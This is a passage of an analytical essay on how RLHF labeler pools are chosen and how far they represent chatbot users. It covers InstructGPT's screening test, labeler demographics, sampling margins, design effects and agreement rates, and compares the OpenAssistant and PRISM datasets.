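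This is strong evidence for detailed guidelines and weaker evidence for small pools, since the same guidelines might work for 200 people. The agreement rates reported by Ouyang and colleagues also give no evidence that the screening test made InstructGPT's labelers more consistent. Labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while held-out labelers, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time, though the two groups may not have faced equally hard comparisons.

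The skill the work requires is a better argument for screening. Labelers tagged 6.9% of InstructGPT's ranking prompts as having sensitive content, and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgment. Someone who responds badly to a user describing abuse could do harm, and a random member of the public may have no experience of such conversations. For many other prompts, such as a request to rewrite an email, a careful reader may be more useful than a typical one.

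The last argument for a small pool is that if labelers only apply the developer's judgment, the developer can't blame them or the public for what the model does. Coyne observes that treating labelers as evidence or as an authority spreads responsibility more widely, which may leave nobody clearly answerable. He also thinks that a company has some right to decide how its product responds, particularly on matters of style.

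OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes ChatGPT's labelers in similar terms. They followed the company's guidelines and discussed them with staff every week. OpenAI also wrote that technology companies must be accountable for their policies. In 2024 it published the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, to guide the people doing RLHF. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have written parts of the text, any employee can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve them. OpenAI also takes public feedback, including through a survey of over 1,000 people reported in *Collective alignment* (2025).

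If labelers apply such a document faithfully, their own backgrounds matter less, and the question becomes whether the people who wrote it represent users. Outsiders can also read a published rule and object to it, which they can't do with an answer that a researcher gave in a private chat room. But no document covers every case. Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse pool even for prescriptive labeling, because labelers will fill any gaps in the guidelines with their own judgment.

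### The case for a broad pool

Members of a group often notice harms to it that outsiders miss. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which people who identified as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic, and non-Black labelers were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Higher toxicity ratings don't prove deeper insight, and those for African American English may reflect prejudice. But if a pool includes only one of the groups being compared, researchers can't tell from its ratings that the groups disagree.

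This argument calls for a diverse pool more than a representative one. One Catholic may be enough to explain what is wrong with the confession joke, as long as the developer doesn't treat her label as noise and let the other 39 outvote her. OpenAI accepted a similar point in its announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which said that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, that group's preferences should carry more weight.

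A broad pool can also give a more accurate estimate of what users want. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) likens building preference data to conducting a survey, and warns that a narrow or opaque choice of labelers may amplify bias in the model. Dropping labelers who disagree with the developers and coaching the rest toward the developers' answers can help a pool extend the developers' judgment, but it would ruin a survey. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) similarly argues that developers enforce agreement because their training methods assume a single target, and that this can suppress real differences of perspective.

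A survey should ask labelers for their own views. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers hired 3,603 labelers in five countries and told them to rely solely on their own opinions and preferences. A developer enforcing a content policy would instead want labelers to apply the policy and set their own views aside. Even a pool of thousands isn't necessarily representative, and the users of a global chatbot live in far more than five countries.

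Cost is a serious objection if the developer wants to know how opinion divides on each output. Röttger and colleagues estimate that this requires dozens or hundreds of labelers per item, and cite a study that used 641 labelers but covered only 15 texts. With 641 labelers per prompt, InstructGPT's 33,000 ranking prompts would have needed about 21 million rankings. A developer that only wants more people to influence the model overall can give each prompt to one person. Having 3,300 people rank ten prompts each takes the same number of rankings as having 40 people rank 825 each, although recruiting and training the larger group would cost more.

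On some questions, neither expertise nor a survey can settle what the model should do. Coyne asks whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The result is a fact, but he argues that refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy, so the public should have binding input. This case is hard for his view because a majority might vote for refusing to state a true result. He does say that labelers' discretion can be limited, but someone else would then have to set the limits.

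OpenAI's 2023 post supports both sides of this argument. The company wanted labelers to follow its guidelines, but it also said that society should collectively make many of the decisions about default behavior and its limits. It said that making all of those decisions itself would break its commitment to avoid undue concentration of power. Even a large, broad pool doesn't fulfill that commitment unless its decisions bind the company, because otherwise the company can ignore any result it dislikes.

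Even in a broad pool, labelers' answers may not express genuine preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that they often don't, and proposes checking how consistent each person's attitudes are. If a labeler picks one of two jokes today but would pick the other tomorrow, her answer is weak evidence of what she wants. It also seems a weak basis for authority, although elections count the votes of undecided people too. The problem is smaller in extension, where labelers apply the designers' standard and don't need a preference of their own.

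Coyne concludes that developers should stop looking for a single ideal pool and instead collect separate judgments for separate questions. Labelers would follow the designers on tone, report community opinion on offensiveness and supply knowledge on medication doses. This seems right, because the best arguments for small and broad pools concern different questions. It would cost more, and someone would still have to weigh gains in helpfulness against losses in politeness. Coyne acknowledges this and says that the developer must again choose among the three roles to decide how to weigh them.

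### "Who are we aligning to?"

Ouyang and colleagues ask this question in a section heading and name several groups that influenced InstructGPT. The first is the labelers, who were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia and gave their preferences as part of a paid job. The second is the researchers themselves, and by proxy OpenAI, because the researchers wrote the instructions and ruled on difficult cases.

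OpenAI's customers influenced the model through their prompts. They contributed an average of 5.35 prompts each to the ranking data, which implies about 5,000 customers, and OpenAI accepted no more than 200 prompts from any one of them. The researchers add that customers may not want what is best for their own users. For example, a company might prefer a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible.

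For most of the project, OpenAI chose its customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which biased the group toward the company's networks. A pool of workers that matched these customers would therefore still have represented an unusual group of people.

Ouyang and colleagues say they wanted to show that their method could fit a model to a particular group's preferences for a particular application. They don't claim that labelers, researchers or customers are the right source of preferences. They think no single model can fit everyone's preferences at once, and suggest building models that different groups could adjust to their own values.

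### Does selecting for agreement rule out representing the public?

Coyne calls a mixture of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent". Representatives of the public need to be independent of the designers. A developer undermines that independence if it selects labelers who agree with its designers, trains them on worked examples and overrules them when they disagree.

Even a mild filter can change a pool a lot. Suppose half of the applicants share the researchers' outlook and agree with them on 80% of test items, while the other half see religion differently and agree on 70%. On a 40-item test with a strict cutoff of 75%, about 84% of the like-minded applicants would pass, compared with 31% of the others, so the like-minded would make up 73% of the pool. OpenAI used soft cutoffs and other criteria too, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not an estimate for InstructGPT's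 pool.

For the most part, InstructGPT's researchers did not claim to represent the public. OpenAI said in its announcement that the influences on the data "do not guarantee" a match with any broader group's preferences. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, so his objection applies only to someone who presents its labelers as the public's representatives. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document this work, finds that most developers also don't claim to represent "human values". But it finds that many give part of the authority to labelers, whose choices then define the developer's objectives in practice.

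The reply answers a charge of false advertising, but it doesn't show that the arrangement was fair to customers. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had made InstructGPT the default on its commercial interface, so customers were using a model shaped by the preferences of a few dozen people they had no say in choosing. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue that an organization building such applications must be able to say whose preferences it included and how it weighed them. Ouyang and colleagues were unusually open about whose preferences they used, but said much less about how much weight they gave each group.

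OpenAI's researchers also made the narrower claim that they had fitted the model to its users' intentions, and they wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. Both aims treat labelers as evidence of what other people want. Coyne considers it a minor inconsistency that OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they could recognize while otherwise treating labelers as extensions of its researchers. His own exception allows a kinder reading, that the researchers wanted to follow what customers meant and what different groups found offensive.

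On that reading, though, OpenAI should have compared candidates' answers with those of the customers and groups whose views it wanted them to recognize, rather than with the researchers' answers. None of its four selection criteria compared a candidate's choice with that of the customer who had written the prompt.

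## How closely can a few dozen screened workers match the users?

OpenAI did not choose InstructGPT's 40 or so labelers to resemble its customers. It sent them a voluntary, anonymous demographic survey, and 19 answered. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and about 89% had a degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, ahead of Americans. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* reports the same kind of data for the labelers of DeepMind's Sparrow, and the two pools look very different.

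| | InstructGPT (19 answers) | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 74% | 48% |
| 65 or older | 0% | 3% |
| Gender | 50% male, 44% female, 6% nonbinary or other | 45% male, 54% female, 1% genderqueer or nonconforming |
| White | 32% | 81% |
| Country | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, and one person from each of seven other countries | all living in the United Kingdom |
| Degree | 89% | required |

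Each of the 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered accounts for about five percentage points, so the 22% who were Filipino are four people. Ten identified as Southeast Asian, but the published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category, so some of the Bangladeshis probably chose that label. Ouyang and colleagues describe the pool as mostly American or Southeast Asian, which leaves out Bangladesh.

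The survey covers only about half of the pool. If all of the 21 or so labelers who didn't answer were under 35, the true share under 35 would be 88%, and if none of them were, it would be 35%. The survey also counts each person once, however many hours they worked.

### Who uses chatbots in 2026

Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's customers by the prompts they sent, not by age, sex or country, so outsiders can't compare the labelers' demographics with the customers'. Much better information is available about today's chatbot users. OpenAI did not recruit its 2022 labelers to match these users, but comparing the two groups gives an idea of how far a pool hired for its skills can differ from a mass public.

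Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT in February 2026. The share was 61% among people aged 18 to 29, 55% among those 30 to 49, 37% among those 50 to 64, and 19% among those 65 and over. Nearly half of American adults are 50 or older, so these rates imply that about three in ten American adults who use ChatGPT are in that age group, compared with at most three of the 19 InstructGPT labelers.

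Users worldwide are probably younger than American users. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), people under 35 still sent the largest share of messages. India is one of ChatGPT's largest markets, and OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* reports that people aged 18 to 24 send more messages there than any other age group. A young pool of workers therefore differs less in age from users worldwide than from American users.

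The pool matches the users most closely on sex. EMARKETER's *GenAI use reaches parity across genders as daily habits diverge* (2026) reports from Pew's data that American men and women use ChatGPT at the same rate, but that men are more likely to use Gemini, Copilot and Grok, and women to use Meta AI. A pool that matched one company's users might therefore not match another's.

InstructGPT's labelers differed greatly from users in country and language. Bangladesh and the Philippines together have less than 4% of the world's people but supplied 44% of the labelers who gave a nationality. Only one of those labelers was Indian. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, whereas InstructGPT's data was almost entirely in English. Three of the labelers who answered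 came from Spanish- or Portuguese-speaking countries in South America, and none identified as Middle Eastern.

Information on education is harder to find. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, cites a 2025 Brookings Institution analysis, which found that 57% of Americans had used generative AI for personal purposes, compared with 67% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. A little over a third of American adults have such a degree, so graduates would make up a little over 40% of these users. This estimate relies on second-hand figures for one country, but it is less than half of the 89% among the labelers.

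The users also change quickly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that in ChatGPT's first few months, about 80% of the weekly users whose sex could be inferred from their names were men. By July 2025, the gap between men and women had narrowed dramatically. A pool of 40 workers that matched the early users would have had 32 men and 8 women, and would have been badly out of date within three years. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the age mix is changing too. In France and Czechia, people aged 35 and over raised their share of messages by more than ten percentage points in a year.

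OpenAI's figures also have gaps. According to *Signals individual data* (2026), the company infers sex from first names and takes ages only from users who state them. The figures cover only individual accounts, so they leave out many businesses like InstructGPT's original customers.

Its age figures are also based on messages, while Pew's are based on people. Suppose a fifth of users are students and each sends five times as many messages as each other user. Students would send 56% of the messages. A developer choosing 40 labelers would need 8 students to match its users or 22 to match their messages. Either choice is defensible, but a developer that says its labelers represent "usage" has chosen to give heavy users more influence.

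### Matching people and matching views

A pool could match the users on every one of these characteristics and still prefer different answers. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are women, and 60% of the women and 50% of the men like short answers, or 55% of all users. Labelers read model outputs all day and may be less patient, so suppose 80% of the women and 70% of the men in the pool like short answers. If three quarters of the labelers are women, 77.5% of the pool likes short answers. Hiring more men to balance the pool lowers this to 75%, which is still 20 points too high because balancing the sexes doesn't remove the effect of the job.

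Labelers who are very different from the users may still agree with them about whether a summary has a wrong date or an email sounds rude.

Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that project managers and clients often decide which values labelers should prioritize. When they do, replacing a Filipino graduate with an American pensioner may make little difference to the preference data.

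Matching also gets harder with each characteristic a developer considers. Two sexes, four age bands, two levels of education and 20 countries make 320 combinations, so a pool of 40 workers leaves at least 280 of them empty. The pool might have the right numbers of women and of people over 65 but no women over 65.

### Forty people drawn at random

Suppose OpenAI had ignored skill, cost and language and drawn 40 people at random from all its users. Nothing would have tilted such a pool toward one view, but chance could still have done so. Say that users divide evenly over whether a chatbot should use emojis, and that each person's view is fixed. In about 95% of random pools, the share in favor will be within this margin of the true share:

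margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/m)

Here p is the share of users who hold the view and m is the number of workers in the pool. If p is 0.5 and m is 40, the margin is about 15 points, so between 35% and 65% of a typical pool could hold the view.

If the draw is random, 40 people represent a billion users almost exactly as well as they represent 10,000, because the number of users doesn't appear in the formula. It therefore hardly matters in a random sample that there are few labelers per user, which critics sometimes point out. With more than a billion ChatGPT users, 40 labelers would be one for every 25 million. A simple random sample of 5,119 adults, the size The Next Web (2026) gives for Pew's sample, has a margin of error of 1.4 points, even though the United States has more than 250 million adults.

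| People drawn at random | Margin on an even split | Chance of missing a group that is 5% of users | Chance of missing a group that is 1% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15.5 points | 13% | 67% |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 0.6% | 37% |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | below 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

Each person drawn at random has a 95% chance of not belonging to a group that makes up 5% of users, so a pool of 40 has a 13% chance (0.95^40) of missing the group entirely. A pool that does include the group will have about two of its members on average, which is too few to show what the group thinks. If the group splits 70–30 on a question, two members will both side with the majority 49% of the time, disagree 42% of the time, and both side with the minority 9% of the time. A random draw would need about 800 people to include 40 members of the group.

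Errors of this size could matter in training. If 55% of users prefer plain answers to technical ones, about one random pool in five will have a majority who prefer technical answers, and about one in ten will be tied. If users are evenly divided, about 27% of pools will split at least 60–40 one way or the other. A reward model trained on a 60–40 split scores the favored kind of answer about 0.4 higher, and tuning can magnify that gap.

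An unequal division of work makes this worse. Statisticians measure the effect by summing the squares of each person's share of the judgments and dividing one by the total. Suppose 8 of the 40 labelers do half the work and the other 32 do the rest, with equal shares within each group. The result is 25.6, so on questions where people's views are fixed, the pool's estimate is no more precise than one from 26 people who share the work equally, and the margin grows to about 19 points.

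### What 33,000 judgments from 40 people reveal

Most preferences that matter in training vary more from prompt to prompt than a view on emojis does. A labeler might choose the shorter answer for a recipe and the longer one for a legal question, so a developer learns more from her judgments on many prompts than from a single judgment. The gain depends on how similar her judgments are.

Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), which is the share of the variation in judgments that comes from lasting differences between people. It ranges from 0, when labelers differ from one another no more than chance would produce, to 1, when each labeler always repeats her own choice, so her second judgment adds nothing to her first.

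The effect on the pool's average takes a few steps to work out. Call the variance of a single judgment V. Of this, ρV comes from the person and (1 − ρ)V from everything else, such as the prompt. If one person makes n judgments, averaging them shrinks the second part to (1 − ρ)V/n but leaves ρV as it was, because her own leaning is in every judgment. Averaging over m people divides the whole sum by m. With mn independent judgments, each from a different person, the variance would have been only V/(mn). Dividing the actual variance by this gives the design effect:

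design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

The design effect is the factor by which collecting several judgments from each person, instead of one, increases the variance of the estimated average. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent judgments that would estimate the population's average just as precisely.

For InstructGPT's ranking prompts, n is about 830 if the prompts were split equally among labelers. Nobody has published ρ for this data, so 0.05 is an assumption. At that value, if labelers choose the longer answer half the time on average, most of them choose it on 28% to 72% of prompts. The design effect is then 1 + 829 × 0.05, or about 42, so the 33,000 labels are about as informative about the population's average as 780 independent ones.

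| ρ | Effective sample size | Margin on an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,000 | ±0.5 points |
| 0.01 | about 3,600 | ±1.6 points |
| 0.05 | about 780 | ±3.5 points |
| 0.2 | about 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 1 | 40 | ±15.5 points |

The last row is the emoji example, where each person's view is fixed, so only the number of people affects the margin of error. For weak, changeable preferences, 40 randomly chosen people would give a much smaller margin than the usual 15 points. But treating all 33,000 labels as independent would give a margin of half a point, when the real margin at a ρ of 0.05 is seven times as large.

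More work from the same people soon stops helping, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of people divided by ρ. For 40 people and a ρ of 0.05, that limit is 800. If OpenAI had doubled every labeler's workload, the effective sample size would have risen from about 780 to about 790. Splitting the original work among 80 people would have raised it to about 1,530, and splitting it among 3,300 people, with ten prompts each, to nearly 23,000.

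The extra judgments are still useful. The effective sample size applies only to estimating what people prefer on average. A reward model also has to learn what makes a good recipe, poem or cover letter, and it would learn far more about those from 33,000 prompts than from 780, even if one person did all the ranking.

The calculation is also too optimistic for narrow subjects. About 365 of the ranking prompts (1.1%) asked for a moral judgment, or nine per labeler. People's moral views are probably more stable than their taste in recipes, so ρ might be 0.3 for these prompts. The effective sample size would then be a little over 100 and the margin about 10 points.

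### How a screening test changes the mix

All the margins so far assume a random draw, but OpenAI selected its labelers partly for agreement with its researchers. Take again the hypothetical 40-item test with a cutoff of 30 agreements, in which like-minded candidates agree with the researchers 80% of the time and the others 70%. The chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(40, k) · a^k · (1 − a)^(40 − k), summed from k = 30 to k = 40

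where a is the candidate's rate of agreement and C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 40. On average, the two groups differ by only four items, with 32 agreements against 28, but the cutoff falls between the two averages. The test therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the like-minded by 84/31, or 2.7, which is how an even field of candidates becomes a pool divided about 73 to 27.

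A minority loses even more of its share. If the candidates who agree less often make up 20% of all candidates, they fill 8% of the pool, or about three of 40 places instead of eight.

| Agreements required | Like-minded who pass | Others who pass | Resulting pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 40 | 84% | 31% | 73 to 27 |
| 60 of 80 | 89% | 20% | 82 to 18 |
| 35 of 40 | 16% | 0.9% | 95 to 5 |

A longer test makes this pool more lopsided because luck matters less, although that normally makes selection fairer. It more reliably separates people who agree 80% of the time from people who agree 70% of the time, even if the remaining disagreements are reasonable. Raising the cutoff to 35 excludes nearly everyone in the 70% group.

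OpenAI's researchers chose workers from anonymized results, so nobody could deliberately favor a nationality or a sex. Hiding names doesn't stop a candidate's outlook from counting against her, because her outlook has already lowered her score.

The test keeps out careless candidates, since someone who guesses at random has about a 1 in 900 chance of agreeing with the researchers at least 30 times. If both groups agreed with the researchers 95% of the time, as they might on clear-cut questions like Sparrow's, nearly all attentive candidates would pass and the two groups would stay evenly mixed. But a test of sensitivity to other people's feelings is bound to include questions on which thoughtful people disagree.

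A larger pool doesn't fix this. Suppose 30% of the like-minded candidates and 70% of the others want a chatbot to decline jokes about religion, and the candidates as a whole are evenly divided. After the test, only 41% of the pool will want it to decline. Hiring 4,000 labelers in the same way would reduce the margin of error to about 1.5 points, but the estimate would still be close to 41% instead of 50%.

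The typical error of an estimate is the square root of the sum of its squared bias and its variance. This error is a little over 9 points for 4,000 labelers who passed this test and about 8 points for 40 people drawn at random from the candidates, so the small random pool would usually be closer to the truth.

Each stage of recruitment multiplies the odds again. If like-minded people are also twice as likely to apply, the same test produces a pool divided about 84 to 16. Reweighting can correct some of this imbalance if the developer knows which labelers belong to which group, but it can't add the views of people who never applied. Calculating the real effect for InstructGPT would require the test results of the candidates OpenAI turned down, which it hasn't published.

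### A pool of 13,500 volunteers

OpenAssistant, a project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, had more than 300 times as many labelers as InstructGPT. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 13,500 volunteers wrote and judged conversations in 35 languages. The resulting dataset has 161,443 messages, a small part of them synthetic, and 461,292 quality ratings. Moderators and other volunteers checked the work.

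A random sample of 13,500 people has a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but the 13,500 labelers described by Kilcher and colleagues were not a random sample of users. Kilcher and colleagues report that 89.1% of the labelers identified as male and that their median age was 26. Women now make up more than half of the ChatGPT users whose sex OpenAI can infer, so the 19 InstructGPT labelers matched the sex ratio of those users much more closely than this larger pool did.

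The 89.1% figure is uncertain. It appears to come from a survey that the project announced on its Discord chat server, and only 270 people answered, about 2% of the volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues warn that this method favored people who were active on Discord at the time. But if half of the volunteers had been women, men would have had to be about eight times as likely as women to answer. A heavily male pool is by far the most likely explanation, though the exact share may be wrong.

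The volunteers were diverse in other ways. They reported very different levels of education and familiarity with AI, and about 40% had never contributed to a community project before. The dataset covers 35 languages, but English and Spanish dominate. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the English to the project's origins among English-speaking machine learning programmers, and the Spanish to publicity from prominent people in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community. If a popular Arabic channel had promoted the project instead, the dataset might have contained far more Arabic.

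A few very active volunteers also supplied much of the data, and the project rewarded them with points and leaderboards. Kilcher and colleagues say this probably gave those volunteers' values and interests too much weight. If 100 of the 13,500 volunteers had supplied half of the judgments and the rest had shared the other half equally, the whole group would have been only as informative as about 400 equally active volunteers on questions where people's views are fixed.

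Several volunteers ranked each set of replies independently, and the project merged their rankings with a voting rule. The rule compares the replies in pairs and settles the pairs one by one, starting with those whose winner got the most votes. If two people rank the replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the merged order is A, B, C, which doesn't show that the third person preferred B to A.

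Merging rankings protects the data from one volunteer's odd taste, but it can also hide a minority's views. Suppose three volunteers rank each set, 11% of volunteers are women, and women and men always disagree about which of two jokes is funnier. Women would then outvote men on only about 3% of the sets, although they supplied 11% of the rankings. Real disagreements are milder, and OpenAssistant's guidelines told volunteers not to rank replies by personal belief, so the effect was surely smaller in practice.

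## Do tests on other workers show that the results carry over?

Labelers who differ from the users in age, country and schooling may still choose the same outputs. The most direct test is to ask people who had no part in the training. The judges who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time came mostly from the pool that had trained it, so Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI also asked new workers to judge the finished models. They also checked how well a reward model trained on some labelers' choices could predict the choices of others.

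### New workers judge the finished models

OpenAI hired the held-out labelers from the same vendors as the training labelers, but did not give them a screening test or use them to produce training data. They preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's about as often as the training labelers did, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the model had not simply overfitted to the training labelers' preferences.

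That conclusion seems right. If InstructGPT had mainly learned the quirks of 40 individuals, its win rate would have fallen among new workers, who would have had no reason to share them. The result is also mildly reassuring about the screening test, since workers who never had to agree with the researchers reached the same overall judgment.

But GPT-3 was easy to beat. In one hand-picked example, a French prompt asked for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. InstructGPT also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks that required using only the text provided. Almost any group of readers would favor a model with these advantages, so the win rate is weak evidence about subtler preferences.

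Two groups can also have the same win rate but disagree about many prompts. Suppose each group prefers InstructGPT on 85% of prompts and GPT-3 on the other 15%. The groups could agree on every prompt, or they could disagree on as many as 30% if they prefer GPT-3 on different prompts. Ouyang and colleagues report how often labelers agree within each group, but not how often held-out labelers agree with training labelers.

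The researchers called this a preliminary experiment. They wrote that more work was needed on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree about what the model should do.

### Four groups of labelers predict the fifth

OpenAI's other test used cross-validation. The researchers split the labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of comparison data. They trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The model's prediction was correct if it gave the higher score to the output the labeler had preferred.

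The preprint reports an accuracy of 72.4 ± 0.4% for the labelers used in training and 69.6 ± 0.9% for the group left out, and calls the difference a small decrease. The supplement to the conference version reverses the two figures. The preprint is almost certainly correct, because a reward model should predict the preferences of the people it was trained on at least as well as those of other people. The supplement probably has the words "inter" and "intra" swapped.

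The reward model beat guessing, which would be correct 50% of the time, by 22.4 percentage points for familiar labelers and 19.6 for new ones. It kept seven eighths of its advantage with the new labelers, which is good evidence that it had learned mostly what the labelers had in common.

However, all five groups had passed the same screening test and worked for the same researchers, who answered their questions in the same chat room. If OpenAI's instructions led the whole pool to favor hedged answers, a reward model trained on four groups would correctly predict that the fifth also favored them, which would raise its accuracy. Although cross-validation can reveal differences within a pool, it can't show whether the whole pool differs from the users.

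### What an agreement rate hides

Guessing alone produces 50% agreement, so the last column below corrects for chance by subtracting 50 from the percentage and dividing by 50. The result is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, as with Fleiss' kappa.

| People compared | Agreement rate | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training labelers with one another | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 0.45 |
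| InstructGPT's held-out labelers with one another | 77.3 ± 1.3% | 0.55 |
| Researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarization project with one another | 73 ± 4% | 0.46 |
| Anthropic's researchers with its labelers | about 63% | 0.26 |

The correction assumes that everyone always picks a winner, but OpenAI's labeling interface encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality. If the researchers counted a tie as a third answer, chance agreement would have been below 50%.

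*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports Anthropic's figure as agreement between the company's labelers and its researchers. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mistakenly present it as agreement among the labelers. The figure shouldn't be compared with the 72.6% for InstructGPT, which measures agreement among labelers. A closer comparison is the 77% agreement between labelers and researchers on OpenAI's summarization project.

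The 63% also comes from only about 320 comparisons, so its margin of error is about five points. Anthropic's researchers suspected the comparisons were a poor sample, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

In the same check, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did, even though it was trained on labelers' choices. A likely explanation is that some of the labelers' disagreement was random error, which largely cancels out when a model is trained on many judgments. So a low agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean that the labelers hold different values.

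Agreement also depends on how hard the comparisons are. Suppose people agree on 90% of easy comparisons and 60% of hard ones. They will agree on 72.6% of all comparisons if 42% are easy, and on about 77% if 58% are easy. That difference in difficulty is enough to explain why InstructGPT's held-out labelers agreed more than its training labelers. The held-out labelers may have had easier comparisons, such as a working answer from InstructGPT against a failed one from GPT-3. Most of the training comparisons were between outputs of models that OpenAI had already trained on demonstrations, and those outputs were probably more alike.

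Better models make comparisons harder. Anthropic's researchers found that their reward model became less accurate when they kept only pairs in which both outputs had high scores. They suggested that this happened because sophisticated answers are harder to tell apart, very good answers have similar scores, and the dataset had few such pairs to learn from. The first two reasons would also make comparisons harder for people. If labelers in 2026 agree less often than InstructGPT's did, the cause may be better outputs rather than worse labelers.

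An agreement rate also doesn't show how disagreement is distributed across comparisons. Labelers would agree 72.6% of the time if every comparison divided them about 84 to 16, and a perfect reward model could then predict a labeler's choice 84% of the time. They would also agree 72.6% of the time if they were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, but then no reward model that ignores who is judging could predict a labeler's choice more than 72.6% of the time.

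InstructGPT's reward model, with 69.6% accuracy on new labelers, would have a lot of room to improve in the first case but be nearly perfect in the second. OpenAI had only one labeler judge most comparisons, so its training data can't show which case is closer to the truth. Even repeated judgments wouldn't show whether an even split means that nobody cares much or that two camps strongly disagree.

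### How a reversal disappears in the average

Requests for moral judgment made up only 0.8% of InstructGPT's test prompts. This makes the overall win rate a poor way to detect moral disagreement, as a short calculation shows:

change in overall win rate = share of prompts affected × change in win rate on those prompts

Suppose the training labelers prefer InstructGPT on 85% of the moral prompts, as they do overall, while another population prefers GPT-3 on 85% of them. InstructGPT's win rate on those prompts would fall by 70 points, from 85% to 15%. Moral prompts make up only 0.8% of the total, so the overall win rate would fall by 0.008 × 70, or about 0.6 points, to 84.4%. The reported error on the 85% was three points either way, so this reversal would have been too small to detect in the overall win rate.

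Requests for opinionated content were more common, at 11.2% of the test prompts. A complete reversal of preferences on these prompts would lower the overall win rate by 7.8 points, which researchers would probably notice. But if the new population had no preference on them, the win rate would fall by only 3.9 points. When two win rates each have an error of three points, the difference between them has an error of about 4.2 points, so this change could also go undetected.

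If fewer than 1% of requests concern morality, a small pool that judges the other 99% well can still serve customers well on average. But even at 0.8%, a service that handled ten million prompts a day would receive 80,000 requests for moral judgment daily. The share also comes from prompts that OpenAI's customers wrote before 2022, nearly half of which were requests to generate text such as advertisements and stories. People who talk to a chatbot about their own lives may ask for moral advice more often.

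The overall win rate is better at revealing differences that affect every prompt. If the held-out labelers had hated long answers and InstructGPT had written longer ones than GPT-3, InstructGPT's win rate should have fallen noticeably.

Researchers could test for moral disagreement by collecting more moral prompts. The test set had 3,196 prompts, and 0.8% of that is only about 26. If the win rate were 85% in one group and 75% in another, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points with 26 prompts. With 400 prompts, it would be about 5.5 points, small enough to detect the difference.

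### Reward models and wider populations

Researchers now have better data for such tests than OpenAI had in 2022. PRISM, a public dataset from 2024, has about 1,500 labelers from 75 countries. They talked to 21 language models and scored the answers to their own prompts, so they didn't have to guess what someone else wanted. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reproduces an example in which a labeler from Mexico asked whether Israel could use nuclear bombs in Gaza. The labeler gave 79 points to an answer that there was no evidence of such a plan and 60 to one that declined to advise on harmful actions.

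*PEBS* (2026) reports a test on PRISM that resembles OpenAI's cross-validation but uses far more people. A reward model trained on data from 1,113 labelers correctly predicted 64% of the choices of 278 others. This is lower than the 69.6% for InstructGPT, but the difference can't be attributed to a more diverse population, because PRISM's conversations also focus more on values, and the models and amounts of data differ. The same project recruited both groups of labelers, so the test shows how well the results carry over to new individuals, but not to a new population.

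Even a correct prediction may reflect little understanding of what a person wants. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 random selections of labelers. Each comparison was in the training data for 20 of these selections and left out of the other five, so they could measure how much the predictions depended on whether it was included.

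On PRISM, the reward model's success on new comparisons depended most on which language models had written the two outputs. It gave higher scores to the style of generally popular models, and did much worse when a labeler had preferred an unpopular model's output. It can therefore predict many strangers' choices from a popular model's style, without learning what suits the person who asked. How strongly a labeler preferred one output made little difference to the reward model's success, except at the extremes.

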